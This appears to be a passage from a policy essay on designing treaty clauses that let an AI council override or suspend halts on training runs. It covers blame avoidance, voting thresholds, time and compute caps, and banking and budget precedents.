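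People also judged the decision to use the die by its result. A players who delegated to the die lost 2.98 points when it produced the unfair split and 0.56 when it produced the fair one, although they had made the same decision. A council that overrides a halt on excellent evidence should likewise expect more blame if it is unlucky and the outcome is bad.

Bartling and Fischbacher propose a measure of responsibility that drafters can use. Each person's share of the responsibility for a bad outcome is the amount by which their action raised its probability, divided by the total increase due to everyone's actions. Suppose observers initially thought a model had a 5% chance of causing a disaster. The council overrides the halt, which raises the chance to 20%. An engineer then removes a safeguard, which raises it to 100%, and the disaster follows. The council contributed 15 of the 95 percentage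 points, or about 16% of the increase, and the engineer contributed 80, or about 84%.

If no engineer intervenes and the model malfunctions by chance, the council made the same decision at the same risk, but this measure gives it all the responsibility because none can be assigned to chance. In the experiments, the measure predicted punishment better than measures based on unfair results or bad intentions. This suggests that council members will be more comfortable overriding a halt when someone else still has to approve the model's release, because that person would share the blame. An extra approval may be a sensible safeguard, but it can also make voting for the override feel safer than it is.

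### Whether people excuse inaction

A council that leaves a halt in place may seem to have done nothing, and people tend to judge harmful inaction more leniently than harmful action. Psychologists call this *omission bias*. The classic experiment, by Spranca, Minsk and Baron in 1991, involves a tennis player who wants his opponent to fall ill before a match. The opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a salad dressing. In one version the player recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing while the opponent orders it.

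Jamison, Yay and Feldman (*Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*) repeated the experiment with 313 people, showing different versions to different participants so that nobody could compare them directly. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards. Participants rated harm through action as more immoral than harm through inaction, by 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations, and held the person more responsible for it, by 0.40 to 0.53.

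These differences are moderate. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who read about the action would give a harsher rating than one who read about the inaction about 61 to 65 times out of 100, where 50 would mean no difference. People tend to judge inaction less harshly, but many will still blame an official for it.

The default determines which choice attracts less blame. If a halt lasts until the council lifts it, a member who stays silent looks less responsible for the cost to the developer. If it lapses without a renewal vote, the same reluctance to act favours the developer. A formal request for an override weakens this protection, because a recorded vote to refuse looks much like an action. Silence may also protect council members less than it did the tennis player, who had no official duty, because the public may expect a council created to supervise AI to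 pay attention.

### How far the laboratory results apply to governments

Receivers in the Zurich experiment knew exactly who had made each decision, what the alternatives were and how much each player gained, which voters rarely know about a government. The players also couldn't offer excuses, and because they were anonymous, receivers couldn't blame them out of dislike for their political party.

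Opinion polls suggest that delegation only sometimes protects governments from blame. Hood cites a British poll taken during a railway crisis in 2000, in which 80% of respondents said that Railtrack, the private company that ran the tracks, should take the blame. In the polls he cites, at most about a quarter of respondents blamed the Labour government. But 42% held the previous Conservative government, which had privatised the railways, greatly to blame. Hood suggests that if the Conservatives had still been in power, they would at least have shared the blame with the company.

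In the same autumn, 63% of respondents to another poll blamed the British government most for rising fuel prices, far more than blamed the oil companies or the oil-exporting countries that had limited production. Ministers set the fuel tax and answered to voters, though they didn't control the price of crude oil. A council that can override a halt is in a similar position during one, whoever built the model or ran the test.

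The experiments are therefore better evidence that people try to shift blame than that governments will succeed in shifting it. Drafters should expect officials to try to pass the decision to someone else, and should check whether the clause makes this easy.

### The budget cuts that delayed flights

The US budget cuts of 2013, known as the *sequester*, show what can happen when a rule hurts people who can complain. Under the Budget Control Act of 2011, automatic cuts would follow unless Congress agreed on at least $1.2 trillion in savings over ten years. The cuts fell on defence, which Republicans wanted to protect, and on domestic programmes, which Democrats wanted to protect, in the hope that both parties would find them unacceptable enough to reach a deal. The same act also arranged blame in another way, by letting members vote against debt-limit increases that went ahead anyway.

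They didn't reach one. After a two-month postponement, cuts of about $85 billion for that year began on 1 March 2013. Republicans said the White House had come up with the idea, and Democrats replied that Republicans in Congress had voted for it. Nobody had to decide to start the cuts, so the parties argued about who had designed them instead.

For several weeks, most people noticed little. On 21 April, the Federal Aviation Administration began putting its employees, including nearly 15,000 air-traffic controllers, on unpaid leave for about one working day in ten. Flights soon ran late. On 25 April the Senate passed the Reducing Flight Delays Act without a recorded vote, and the House passed it the next day by 361 votes to 41, just before a week's recess. The unpaid leave ended that weekend.

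The act let the Secretary of Transportation move up to $253 million into the agency's operations from other transport accounts, mainly grants for improving airports. This was about 0.3% of the year's cuts. The carve-out left the total unchanged and the rest of the sequester in force. Head Start, the federal preschool programme for poor families, lost places for about 57,000 children that year, but Congress didn't pass a bill to rescue it that spring.

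Late flights were probably not the worst thing the sequester did. But passengers felt the harm at once and knew its cause, the airlines could lobby on their behalf, and the repair was cheap. A child without a preschool place may suffer for longer, but the effects appear slowly and the parents have no trade association to lobby for them.

A halt on a deployed model could go the same way. Suppose the council shuts down a model used by hospitals, banks and several million students. Hospitals and banks would call their governments on the first morning, and the council would probably restore their access within days. Small charities that relied on the model might wait for months. The order in which users regained access would have little to do with risk. If the test had shown that the model could break into well-defended computer systems, a bank's internal network might be one of the worst places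 to switch it back on.

Drafters can reduce this problem by deciding before any halt which uses may continue and what evidence each user must provide. They should also decide who chooses what to shut down first. Republicans accused the Obama administration of choosing to cut air traffic controllers' hours to make the budget cuts hurt, while the administration said the law left it little choice. A developer under a halt could try to make it hurt by first cutting off the customers whose complaints would reach ministers fastest.

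Training halts are different because most of the cost falls on one or a few firms. The public doesn't lose a service it already uses, since the model doesn't exist yet. The developer has a great deal to gain from an override and will lobby hard for one, while the people who would bear the risk may never hear about the request. The danger here is a quiet override of the whole halt, because there is no visible disruption, such as passengers stuck at an airport, to draw attention to it. Publishing each request when it arrives would at least give opponents a chance to respond before the vote.

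### Whether more blame leads to better decisions

People who expect to justify a decision sometimes think about it more carefully, so there is a case for making officials answer for their overrides. A member whose vote is recorded by name has a reason to read the test results. But fear of blame can also stop officials from correcting a false alarm. If an override that goes wrong ends careers and an unnecessary halt only annoys a company, a sensible minister will leave the halt in place.

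As before, an override is worthwhile when the probability of real danger is below D/L, where D is the harm done by the halt and L is the loss the halt could prevent. An official worried only about blame will instead override when that probability is below k/m, where k is the blame for keeping the halt and m is the blame if an override ends badly.

An official for whom m is a hundred times k overrides only when the probability of danger is below 1%. If L is ten times D, an override is worthwhile at any probability below 10%, so at 5% the official keeps a halt that does more harm than good. If L is a thousand times D, an override is worthwhile only below 0.1%, but the official will still override at 0.5%, which is five times that limit.

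Officials can be too timid about moderate dangers and too bold about extreme ones because the blame they face has a ceiling. A minister can lose a job and a reputation, but a disaster a thousand times worse doesn't bring a thousand times the punishment. Lobbying makes the boldness worse, since developers can make life unpleasant for officials who keep a halt in place.

Officials may also overestimate the blame they will face. Wenzelburger (2014), in *Blame avoidance, electoral punishment and the perceptions of risk*, points to findings that voters don't systematically punish governments for cutting the welfare state, although blame avoidance theory had treated such cuts as electorally dangerous. Miller and Reeves, in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, found in experiments that leaders did better in a crisis by accepting responsibility than by deflecting it, because people then thought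 more highly of their leadership, though avoiding the crisis was better still. A council member who openly defends a reasonable override may therefore survive politically if it fails, but neither finding concerns anything as bad as an AI catastrophe.

For moderate dangers, the clause should make it less frightening to correct a false alarm. It could require the council to vote on every request by a fixed date and record the names of those who refuse as well as those who agree, so that doing nothing is no longer the safe choice. This is risky for extreme dangers, because officials are already too willing to lift the halt and this would increase the blame for keeping it. Increasing the blame for a bad override won't help much once members already stand to lose their careers, so caution has to come from another rule, such as requiring more votes to lift a halt.

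## Set the size of the vote needed to override

A council of fifteen could require eight, ten or twelve votes to override a halt. Call an override *warranted* if lifting the halt does less harm than keeping it, and *unwarranted* if it does more. Suppose each member backs a warranted override with probability 0.8 and an unwarranted one with probability 0.4, and that members decide independently. The chance that exactly j members vote in favour is C(15, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)¹⁵⁻ʲ, where p is the probability that any one member votes in favour and C(15, j) is the number of ways to pick j members out of fifteen. Adding this up for every j from the required number of votes to fifteen gives the chance that the override passes.

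| Votes required | Unwarranted overrides that pass, independent members | Warranted overrides that pass, independent members | Unwarranted overrides that pass, three blocs | Warranted overrides that pass, three blocs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 21.3% | 99.6% | 35.2% | 89.6% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 93.9% | 35.2% | 89.6% |
| 12 | 0.2% | 64.8% | 6.4% | 51.2% |

Suppose the council receives a hundred requests and ten are warranted. If members vote independently, raising the requirement from eight votes to ten prevents about sixteen unwarranted overrides and blocks, on average, less than one warranted override. Raising it from ten to twelve prevents about three more unwarranted overrides but also blocks about three warranted ones. The second increase is worthwhile only if a bad override does more harm than a needless halt, so drafters might require twelve votes where the trigger indicates a possible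 catastrophe and ten for lesser dangers.

However, governments rarely decide alone. The last two columns of the table assume three blocs of five members who all vote the same way, and each bloc has the same probabilities of backing an override as a single member did before. Eight votes and ten votes then both require two blocs, so raising the threshold from eight to ten has no effect. The chance that at least two blocs back an unwarranted override is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³, or 35.2%, about ten times the figure for independent members at the ten-vote threshold. A twelve-vote threshold requires all three blocs, and nearly half of warranted overrides fail.

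Drafters should estimate how many independent judgments the council will make, which may be far fewer than its seats. If members follow a bloc leader because they lack expertise, the council could give each member its own technical adviser and collect written opinions before members confer. These steps won't help much if members follow an ally for reasons unrelated to AI.

### What the last member can ask for

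Raising the requirement also gives individual members more bargaining power. If members vote independently and the override is warranted, the chance that one particular member's vote decides the result is 0.9% when the council requires eight votes, 8.6% when it requires ten and 25% when it requires twelve.

Suppose an override needs ten of fifteen votes, and nine members support restarting an American training run while five firmly oppose it. The remaining member has no AI industry and loses little while the halt lasts, so it can demand access to the finished model, or help in an unrelated trade dispute, in exchange for its vote. If only three members were opposed, three would be undecided, and the supporters could make a deal with whichever one asked for least.

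How much an override's supporters must concede to win votes also depends on how much they dislike what happens if the vote fails. The Daily Economy's *One Vote Away*, an opinion piece about US budgets, argues that the decisive voter in Congress accepts high spending to avoid a government shutdown, and would be less likely to give way if last year's budget carried on instead. A halt that cuts off hospitals puts the governments seeking an override in a similar position, because waiting would do too much harm. Exemptions agreed beforehand would let them refuse a bad deal.

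Trading favours for votes can defeat the purpose of a supermajority. The Tax Policy Center describes a 2015 study of US states between 1970 and 2007, which found that in states with many legislative districts, requiring a supermajority for budgets or new taxes was more likely to increase spending. One explanation is that leaders had to win over more representatives, and did so with favours. On an AI council, the obvious favour is a vote for another override. Three governments, each with a halted developer, could agree to vote for one another's overrides and lift all three halts, even if none of the overrides would have had enough votes without the deal. Voting on each halt separately makes this harder, but governments can still promise votes in private.

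### Decide what the fraction refers to

A two-thirds requirement is ambiguous unless the clause says two thirds of what. Suppose three of the council's fifteen members are absent and two abstain. Two thirds of the membership is ten votes, so all ten members who vote would have to agree. Two thirds of the votes cast is seven, which is less than half the council. If the clause counts only votes cast, a government that wanted the override but not the blame could help it pass by staying away.

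The US Senate sets some waiver thresholds as a share of those voting and others as a share of all members. According to the Senate Budget Committee's *Budget Points Of Order*, senators can waive a rule about economic assumptions with a simple majority of those voting, but waiving the rule that protects the Social Security surplus takes three fifths of all members. Absences can decide the result when the threshold is a share of all members. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 61* records a waiver that failed with 58 votes for and 40 against, and the two senators who voted neither way could have passed it.

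The vote needed to override a halt is better set as a share of the full membership than of those who vote, because low turnout then can't make an override easier. Members would need substitutes or a secure way to vote remotely. Otherwise, an emergency when many members are away could leave the council unable to act.

On a two-member council, a two-thirds rule requires both votes. The US-Chinese council proposed by Scher and colleagues can add other countries later. If it used a two-thirds rule and added a third member, the new member and one founder could outvote the other founder. Each founder would therefore have a reason to keep new members out. For a small council, the clause should list the number of votes required at each size and name any government whose consent is always necessary.

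Giving a single member a veto protects that member best, but it lets one government block every override, or demand whatever concessions the others will make in return for its consent. Requiring separate majorities in two bodies is a less extreme safeguard. For instance, the council could vote first and a board of independent scientists second, so a developer that had won over the governments would still have to persuade the scientists.

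Changing the number of votes needed to override a halt should take at least that many votes. Otherwise, a smaller majority could lower the threshold first. This is possible with the filibuster, in which US senators block a vote by prolonging debate. Doran (2018) points out in *Legislative Entrenchment and Federal Fiscal Policy* that senators can defeat a filibuster either with a supermajority or with a majority that agrees to amend the Senate's rules. The supermajority requirement therefore lasts only as long as a majority wants to keep it.

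### The exception for failing banks

American banking law has an override that combines several of these safeguards. In the 1980s, regulators often let troubled banks stay open, and the eventual losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with the *least-cost rule*, which requires the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the insurer of bank deposits, to deal with a failing bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least. Customers with more than the insured amount, now $250,000, may lose some of their money.

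Officials can set the rule aside under the *systemic risk exception* if following it would seriously harm the economy or financial stability and another course would avoid or reduce the harm. At least two thirds of the FDIC's board and two thirds of the Federal Reserve Board must recommend this in writing. With every seat filled, that means four of the FDIC's five board members and five of the Federal Reserve Board's seven, so two people on the FDIC's board can block an exception. If both boards recommend it, the Treasury Secretary decides after consulting the President. The Secretary must record the decision and notify Congress, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, must review it.

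Nobody used the exception for almost seventeen years. GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2010) describes its first use, during the financial crisis. On 29 September 2008, the Secretary invoked it for Wachovia, then the fourth-largest US banking organisation. Citigroup had agreed to buy Wachovia's banking business if the FDIC covered losses beyond the first $42 billion on a $312 billion pool of loans. A few days later Wachovia agreed to merge with Wells Fargo without any help, so the FDIC never provided the guarantee.

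On 14 October, the Secretary invoked the exception again, this time for the whole industry. The FDIC guaranteed new bank debt and certain large accounts, and institutions raised more than $600 billion under the debt guarantee. Both healthy and weak banks could join. GAO found some legal support for this broad reading of the exception, but also had doubts. The FDIC later extended both guarantees, and officials concluded that the first extensions didn't require a new decision by the Secretary. The third use, in January 2009, allowed the FDIC to share losses on about $300 billion of Citigroup's assets.

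Regulators announced two more rescues, one for Bank of America and one for investors buying distressed loans. Both boards recommended them, but the Secretary never made a formal decision on either. The announcement alone probably reassured Bank of America's investors, and the bank later paid $425 million to cancel a guarantee it had never formally received. GAO called such announcements "de facto determinations". They worked partly like overrides, but without a formal decision the Secretary had no duty to record reasons or notify Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) counts both announcements, so it lists five uses in 2008 and 2009, while GAO lists three.

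If an AI council announces that it "expects" to lift a halt, the developer could raise money and book computing time in response, and council members would then find it awkward to vote no. The clause should forbid the council to announce an expected override before the vote.

Congress narrowed the exception in 2010, letting the FDIC use it only when winding up a failed bank. Regulators next used it in March 2023, after customers rushed to withdraw money from Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank. About 88% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits and 67% of Signature's were uninsured, and regulators feared that losses would start runs elsewhere. A second audit, GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), found that the process took roughly two days. Both boards voted unanimously, and the Secretary let the FDIC protect every depositor. The FDIC estimates the cost at $16.7 billion and charged it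 to 110 banks with large uninsured deposits.

So two supermajorities and a cabinet member can act within a weekend, which weakens the objection that a demanding vote is useless in an emergency. It's less clear that the votes filtered out bad proposals. The boards approved all five of the announced rescues in 2008 and 2009, and the 2023 request. If the members of two full boards had voted independently, each with a 0.8 chance of agreeing, both boards would have approved any one request about 63% of the time and all six about 6% of the time.

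These may have been strong cases, and officials probably didn't announce rescues they expected the boards to reject. But the two agencies also shared data and worked under the same pressure, often before markets reopened. An AI council could be just as united if its members read the same test results while one developer warned that continuing the halt would be disastrous, and a second vote would then add little.

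A bank's size also seems to have affected whether it received an exception. Many small banks failed during the crisis without an exception of their own, while the individual rescues went to three of the largest banks in the country. An AI council could likewise report a low override rate while granting an override to every leading developer, so it should publish the rate for the largest developers separately.

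Both audits warned about *moral hazard*, meaning that people take more risks when they expect someone else to cover their losses. Banks might lend more recklessly if they expect a rescue, and large depositors might stop checking whether their bank is sound. For the 2025 audit, GAO reviewed eighteen studies and interviewed four academics, who generally agreed that the exception could have this effect. GAO didn't measure whether banks actually took more risks after 2023. It concluded that the rescue probably helped calm markets, but couldn't separate its effect from that of an emergency lending programme announced at the same time.

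An AI developer that expected an override could likewise spend less on safeguards and start runs that it knew might set off the trigger. The council could make the developer pay for the extra testing and monitoring, as banks pay for the FDIC's losses. But no fee could repay the victims of a catastrophe, so charging one is a much weaker safeguard here than in banking.

### Whether supermajorities restrain legislatures

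Budget rules provide a longer record of override votes, many of which failed. The *Byrd rule* stops US senators from adding unrelated provisions to certain budget bills with limited debate time. Waiving it takes three fifths of the membership, normally sixty votes. The Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Reconciliation Process* (2022) reports that senators rejected 60 of the 69 motions to waive it between 1985 and 2022.

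That figure probably makes the rule look stricter than it is. An older Congressional Research Service report explains that budget rules of this kind apply only when a senator objects, so the count leaves out violations that no senator objected to. It also leaves out provisions that leaders removed because they expected to lose. Refusing a waiver also disrupts little, because the Senate strikes the offending provision and keeps the rest of the bill, whereas an AI council that refused an override would have to stop an entire training run.

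A three-fifths vote is achievable. In July 2022 senators voted 64 to 33 to waive a budget objection to a bill that subsidised chip factories, according to the Senate Democrats' *Roll call vote* (2022). The *Make Rules Matter Resolution* would require two thirds for certain waivers, according to Legilist's summary. If the 2022 waiver had needed two thirds of all senators, it would have fallen three votes short.

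A simple majority can be a weak barrier to an override. Japan's Public Finance Act prohibits borrowing to cover ordinary deficits, but the legislature can permit it by passing a special act. Arawatari and Ono (2026), in *Optimal Supermajority Threshold for Suspending Fiscal Rules*, explain that the ruling party usually has the votes, and that repeated special acts have made the prohibition ineffective. If the governments that want to keep training already hold eight of the fifteen seats on an AI council, an eight-vote rule would probably fail in the same way.

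Arawatari and Ono also built a mathematical model of two parties that prefer different kinds of public spending. The party in power borrows too much because it may lose the next election. A spending limit restrains it unless it holds enough seats to suspend the limit. In the model, the best threshold for suspension is more than half the seats but less than all of them. This threshold is lower when the parties' preferences are further apart, and higher when the spending limit is looser.

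These results depend on counting a party's supporters in proportion to its seats, so a bigger majority has a better claim to spend. This reasoning makes little sense for an AI halt, because a large majority of governments may still be wrong about a test, and many of the people at risk may have no vote. The link between the limit and the threshold still seems useful, because a trigger that goes off only at very dangerous levels will produce few false alarms, so the council can make overrides difficult. A low trigger that halts every large run will need an easier route for exceptions.

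US states offer the best evidence on whether the effect lasts, because sixteen of them require a supermajority to raise taxes. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, which opposes these rules, compares states in *Six Reasons Why Supermajority Requirements to Raise Taxes Are a Bad Idea*. Since 1980, taxes have ranged from 9.7% to 10.8% of personal income in the seven states with strict rules, and from 9.7% to 10.9% in states without a broad requirement. The comparison seems to show that the rules have no effect.

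States chose whether to adopt supermajority rules for tax increases, so simple comparisons between states can misjudge the rules' effect. If voters who already disliked taxes were more likely to demand a supermajority, a comparison would overstate the effect, because taxes would be low in those states anyway. Knight (2000), in *Supermajority voting requirements for tax increases*, argues instead that states inclined to tax were more likely to adopt the rule, so simple comparisons understate its effect. Knight corrected for fixed differences between states and used the difficulty of amending each state's constitution to separate the rule's effect from attitudes to tax. On this evidence, supermajority rules significantly reduced taxes.

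They may not do so for long. Lee (2021), in *Do States Circumvent Constitutional Supermajority Voting Requirements to Raise Taxes?*, found that the effect faded about a decade after a state adopted the rule. In an earlier summary of the research, which used data from 47 states between 1960 and 2008, Lee (2019) describes taxes falling at first as a share of personal income, then slowly returning to their original level. Lee also found that fees rose in states with and without the rule, which counts against the common suspicion that states were raising fees instead of taxes. So nobody has a good explanation for why the effect faded, and drafters can't simply close a loophole to prevent it.

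An AI treaty would have the same selection problem. Governments that agree to a twelve-vote override are probably already worried about AI. If they override few halts in the first five years, the reason may be their caution rather than the voting rule, and that caution could disappear after an election. A better test of the rule would be whether the council still refuses override requests when most of its members want the run to continue.

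### Who gets the blame

A broad vote spreads the blame for an override that goes wrong. Suppose an override needs ten of the council's fifteen votes. If it passes by ten to five, any one of the ten could have stopped it by voting no. If it passes unanimously, each member can say afterwards that their vote alone would not have stopped it. Members who are nervous about an override will therefore want more members to vote for it with them. They may delay a vote they could already win until more governments join, or put pressure on the last few to make it unanimous.

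A higher vote requirement concentrates the blame for keeping a halt on fewer members. Six members can block an override that needs ten votes, and four can block one that needs twelve. The US Senate's sixty-vote threshold for ending debate similarly lets 41 senators prevent a vote on a bill that 59 support, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *How to Move the Senate from Debate to Decision* (2026) points out. If the halt later looks needless, the developer can name the few governments that blocked the override.

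A stricter rule could therefore make members more willing to vote yes. In the earlier example, each member backs an unwarranted override with probability 0.4, and 3.4% of these overrides pass when the council requires ten votes. Suppose the council raises the requirement to twelve, and fear of being one of four holdouts raises the probability to 0.6. Then 9.1% of unwarranted overrides would pass, more than under the looser rule. Nobody has measured how strongly members would react, but small countries that depend on a larger one for trade or defence would be the easiest to pressure.

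Requiring a few more votes to override a halt won't help much if the members who need to vote no can't risk doing so. The clause could let any four members require a second, independent test before the council votes. A government under pressure could then ask for better evidence without openly opposing its ally. Each group should get only one request per halt, with a fixed deadline for the test, or four members could keep a harmless model idle indefinitely.

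## Limit a suspension in time and scope

A council that can't tell whether an alarm is false may prefer to set the halt aside for a while, and it will probably find the votes more easily than for a permanent override. Suppose ten of the fifteen members agree to let a halted training run continue for 90 days. The drafter has to settle several things before that vote means much:

- *Length*: how many days the suspension lasts.
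- *Start date*: when the days begin to count. If they count from the moment training resumes, a developer can save its 90 days until it has more chips, so the date of the vote is safer.
- *Extensions*: how many the council may grant, and by what vote.
- *Total time*: the most days that one developer may spend outside the halt, counting every suspension it receives.
- *Activities*: whether the developer may train the model, test it, sell access to it or use it in its own research.
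- *The return of the halt*: which records and copies of the model the developer must keep, and which uses must stop.

### The model remains after the suspension ends

An end date is a weak safeguard against mistakenly suspending a halt on AI training, though people usually defend short suspensions by saying that a mistake will last only until that date. When a 90-day suspension ends, the halt returns, but the developer keeps whatever it trained in the meantime.

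A 90-day suspension may look too short to do much harm, because it would cover less than half of a leading training run. Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, found that the time developers spend training leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months waste money, because a developer that started later could use better chips and methods. On its central estimate, training times will reach this limit around May 2027, though the date could plausibly fall anywhere from 2025 to 2029. If they reach it in May 2027, a leading run in December 2026 would last about seven and a half months, and 90 days is about 40% of that.

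But a halt rarely interrupts a run on its first day. If halts were equally likely at every point, 40% of halted runs would have 90 days or less left, and a single suspension would let them all finish. The share is probably higher when the trigger is a test of ability, because models tend to pass such tests late in training. A model that solves its tenth hacking task after six months needs only another 45 days to finish its run.

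The developer can also use more chips. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that the largest known data centre has the equivalent of roughly 700,000 H100 chips. At half their maximum speed, those chips could repeat the run in about 17 days, or five times in 90 days. A 90-day suspension may therefore allow everything the halt was meant to prevent.

### Limits on computing power and use

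A compute limit deals with the extra chips directly. If the council allowed 10²⁶ further operations, the same data centre would use them up in just over three days and then have to stop, however much of the 90 days was left.

Compute limits also have problems. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, so a fixed limit would become noticeably looser within a year. A nearly finished model may also need very little more training to become dangerous. Developers also use a lot of computing power outside the main training run. When Epoch AI examined the accounts of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, it had to separate the cost of final training runs from the total cost of research computing. If a limit covered only "the run", the developer could continue the work as an experiment, so the limit should cover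 all computation on the halted model and anything derived from it.

The council can also restrict what the developer does with the model, and the restrictions should depend on the reason for the suspension. If hospitals need the model to find holes in their software, the council can let a named group of defenders use it without further training. If members doubt the test, they can permit more testing. Only a reason such as a rival state's training run would justify letting the developer continue training, and even that wouldn't by itself justify letting the developer sell the result.

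These restrictions target the danger most directly, but they will be the hardest for inspectors to check. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can find out what the chips are doing, and a developer with permission to test a model could secretly use its answers to train another one.

I would use all three limits together and end the suspension as soon as the developer reaches any of them. The council could also set a second trigger, so that a model allowed to continue after solving ten tasks must stop again at thirteen. Otherwise the suspension switches off the tests when their results matter most.

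The European Union's budget rules combine limits in a similar way. Member states can spend extra on energy security, up to 0.3% of GDP in any one year and 0.6% in total over 2026–2028, according to Xinhua's *European Commission backs Italy's bid for defense, energy spending flexibility* (2026). A state that uses its full allowance in the first two years has nothing left for the third. An AI council could allow 10²⁶ operations in any one suspension and twice that in total.

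### When the halt returns

Perez found that none of the forty instruments in his survey fully specifies what operators must preserve after a stop. Before training resumes under a suspension, the developer should save a copy of the model, along with its logs and test results. Testers could then compare the saved model with the new one to see what the extra training added.

Deciding what to do with the new model is harder. The council could order the developer to delete it, but it would be hard to prove that no other copy existed, and deletion would destroy evidence that testers might need. Alternatively, the developer could lock the model in storage that opens only with the inspectors' consent. This keeps the evidence, but it also leaves the developer with a valuable asset it can't use, and so a strong reason to lobby for another suspension. Locking still seems better to me, provided that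 the inspectors control the storage from the first day of the suspension, so that they don't have to search for copies when it ends.

Neither option removes what the developer's staff learned or the improvements the model made to other systems. The council has to prevent both in advance by barring the developer from using the model to write research code or produce training data during the suspension.

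A suspension clause should also cover work that is unfinished when the suspension ends. The EU lets governments exceed their spending limits to pay for defence. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation allowing Spain to deviate from the maximum growth rates* (2026), this exception ends in 2028, but Spain can still use it afterwards for military equipment that it ordered before the end date. This makes sense for tanks, which arrive years after they are ordered. If an AI clause copied it, a developer could start a training run just before the suspension ended and finish it months after the halt returned. Training should stop on the end date, whatever stage it has reached. Hospitals that already relied on a deployed model could have a short, fixed period to switch to another.

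### How extensions add up

Suppose each suspension lasts T days and the council extends it with probability r each time it runs out. The first period is certain, the next happens with probability r, the one after that with probability r², and so on. The expected time outside the halt is therefore

T + rT + r²T + … = T/(1 − r).

If the clause allows at most n periods, including the first, the sum is T(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r). The table gives this sum in days for suspensions of 90 days each.

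| Chance of each extension | No cap | Cap of 270 days | Cap of 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 180 | 158 | 135 |
| 0.7 | 300 | 197 | 153 |
| 0.9 | 900 | 244 | 171 |
| 0.95 | 1,800 | 257 | 176 |

Drafters can't know r when they write the clause, and without a cap the length of a suspension depends heavily on it. A council that extends nine times in ten keeps the halt off, on average, five times as long as one that extends half the time. With a cap of 270 days, the average difference is less than three months. Some uncapped suspensions would also last much longer than average. At r = 0.9, an uncapped suspension has a 12% chance of still running after 1,800 days, or nearly five years.

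Shortening each suspension may not help. If the council cut the length from 90 days to 30, it would vote three times as often, and members might start to treat the votes as a formality. If the chance of each extension rose from r = 0.9 to above about 0.97, the suspension would last longer in total than under the 90-day limit.

The formula also assumes that r stays the same, but each extension may make the next one easier. If the first extension passes with probability 0.5, the second with 0.7 and all later ones with 0.9, the expected total is 450 days, compared with 180 if the probability stays at 0.5.

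A cap works only if the council can't get around it by calling the next extension a new suspension. Every suspension that a developer receives for the same model or its successors should count toward the cap, whatever the stated reason, and a gap of a few days shouldn't reset the count. Once the developer reaches the cap, the halt returns unless the council passes a full override by a larger vote.

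Even 180 days may be too long for training, since it covers most of a seven-and-a-half-month run, so the suspension of a training run has to be limited mainly by compute. The time cap is better suited to deployed models, where stopping access on the last day still prevents further harm.

### The deadline for failing banks

American law on failing banks combines deadlines, extensions and activity limits. The rules, in govinfo's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, apply to *critically undercapitalized* banks. These are banks whose tangible equity, roughly the owners' own money, has fallen below a level that regulators must set at 2% of assets or higher.

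Within 90 days, the bank's regulator must appoint a receiver to take it over or, with the FDIC's agreement, a conservator to run it. The regulator can try something else if the FDIC agrees and the regulator documents why this would better protect the deposit insurance fund. That decision lapses after another 90 days, and the takeover goes ahead unless the regulator makes a new one.

A stricter limit applies later. The regulator must appoint a receiver if the bank is still critically undercapitalized, on average, during the calendar quarter beginning 270 days after its trouble began. The average can't be calculated until that quarter ends, so the deadline falls about a year after the start, although people sometimes call it a 270-day deadline. Using an average prevents a bank from escaping by improving its figures for a single day.

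Even then there is an exception, though few banks could meet its terms. The bank must have positive net worth, be following an approved plan to rebuild its capital, be profitable or on a lasting path to profit, and be reducing its share of bad loans. The head of the regulator and the FDIC's chair must both certify that the bank is viable and not expected to fail. Each extra period therefore requires a new decision.

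Meanwhile, the bank needs the FDIC's written approval to make major deals outside its usual business, change its accounting methods in any important way, pay excessive bonuses, or attract money by offering interest rates well above the local norm. These limits make it harder for the owners to gamble with insured deposits while they wait. For an AI developer, an equivalent rule would ban moving the run to a larger data centre or changing how the developer records test results during the suspension.

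I think this is the best model of the three precedents, but it has an advantage that an AI council would lack. Regulators can track a bank's capital from quarter to quarter to see whether the extra time is helping. A council would need to choose something comparable at the outset, such as a security upgrade that the developer must finish by day 60.

### Seventeen postponements of Medicare's fee cuts

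Congress had no such limits when it overrode cuts to doctors' fees under Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people. A 1997 law set a spending target and a formula that cut future fees if spending exceeded the target. The formula cut fees by 4.8% in 2002. Congress then passed seventeen laws between 2003 and 2014 to override further cuts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments* (2015).

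The longest of these overrides lasted two years and the shortest one month. Congress needed five to cover 2010, and three times that year one ran out before the next became law. The first two gaps didn't matter, because Medicare has to wait at least fourteen days before paying a claim. The third lasted until 25 June, so Congress backdated the new fees to 1 June.

Sixteen extensions followed the first override. If each had a 50% chance of passing, the chance of all sixteen passing was 1 in 65,536. At 90% each (r = 0.9), it was about 19%. The votes weren't independent, but this still suggests that anyone who expected Congress to let the cuts happen about half the time was badly wrong.

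Part of the reason is that the cuts grew while Congress postponed them. Under the original rules, Medicare would recover the overspending gradually, with fees falling by no more than 7% a year. From 2006, each new law stated that when it expired, fees would be calculated as if it had never existed, so all the missed cuts would arrive together. Doctors faced a cut of 27.4% in January 2012 and 26.5% a year later, and few politicians wanted to explain such a cut to patients whose doctors might stop seeing them.

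Repealing the formula also had a high estimated cost, because official forecasts had to assume that the cuts would happen. In July 2012, just freezing fees for ten years was estimated to cost $273 billion, so another short postponement looked cheap by comparison. Slower spending on doctors brought the estimate down to $138 billion by February 2013, and committees in both chambers backed repeal that year. The Senate finally voted for it by 92 to 8 in April 2015, when a 21.2% cut was about to take effect (Backer, 2015, *Medicare legislation repeals flawed physician payment formula, avoids cuts*).

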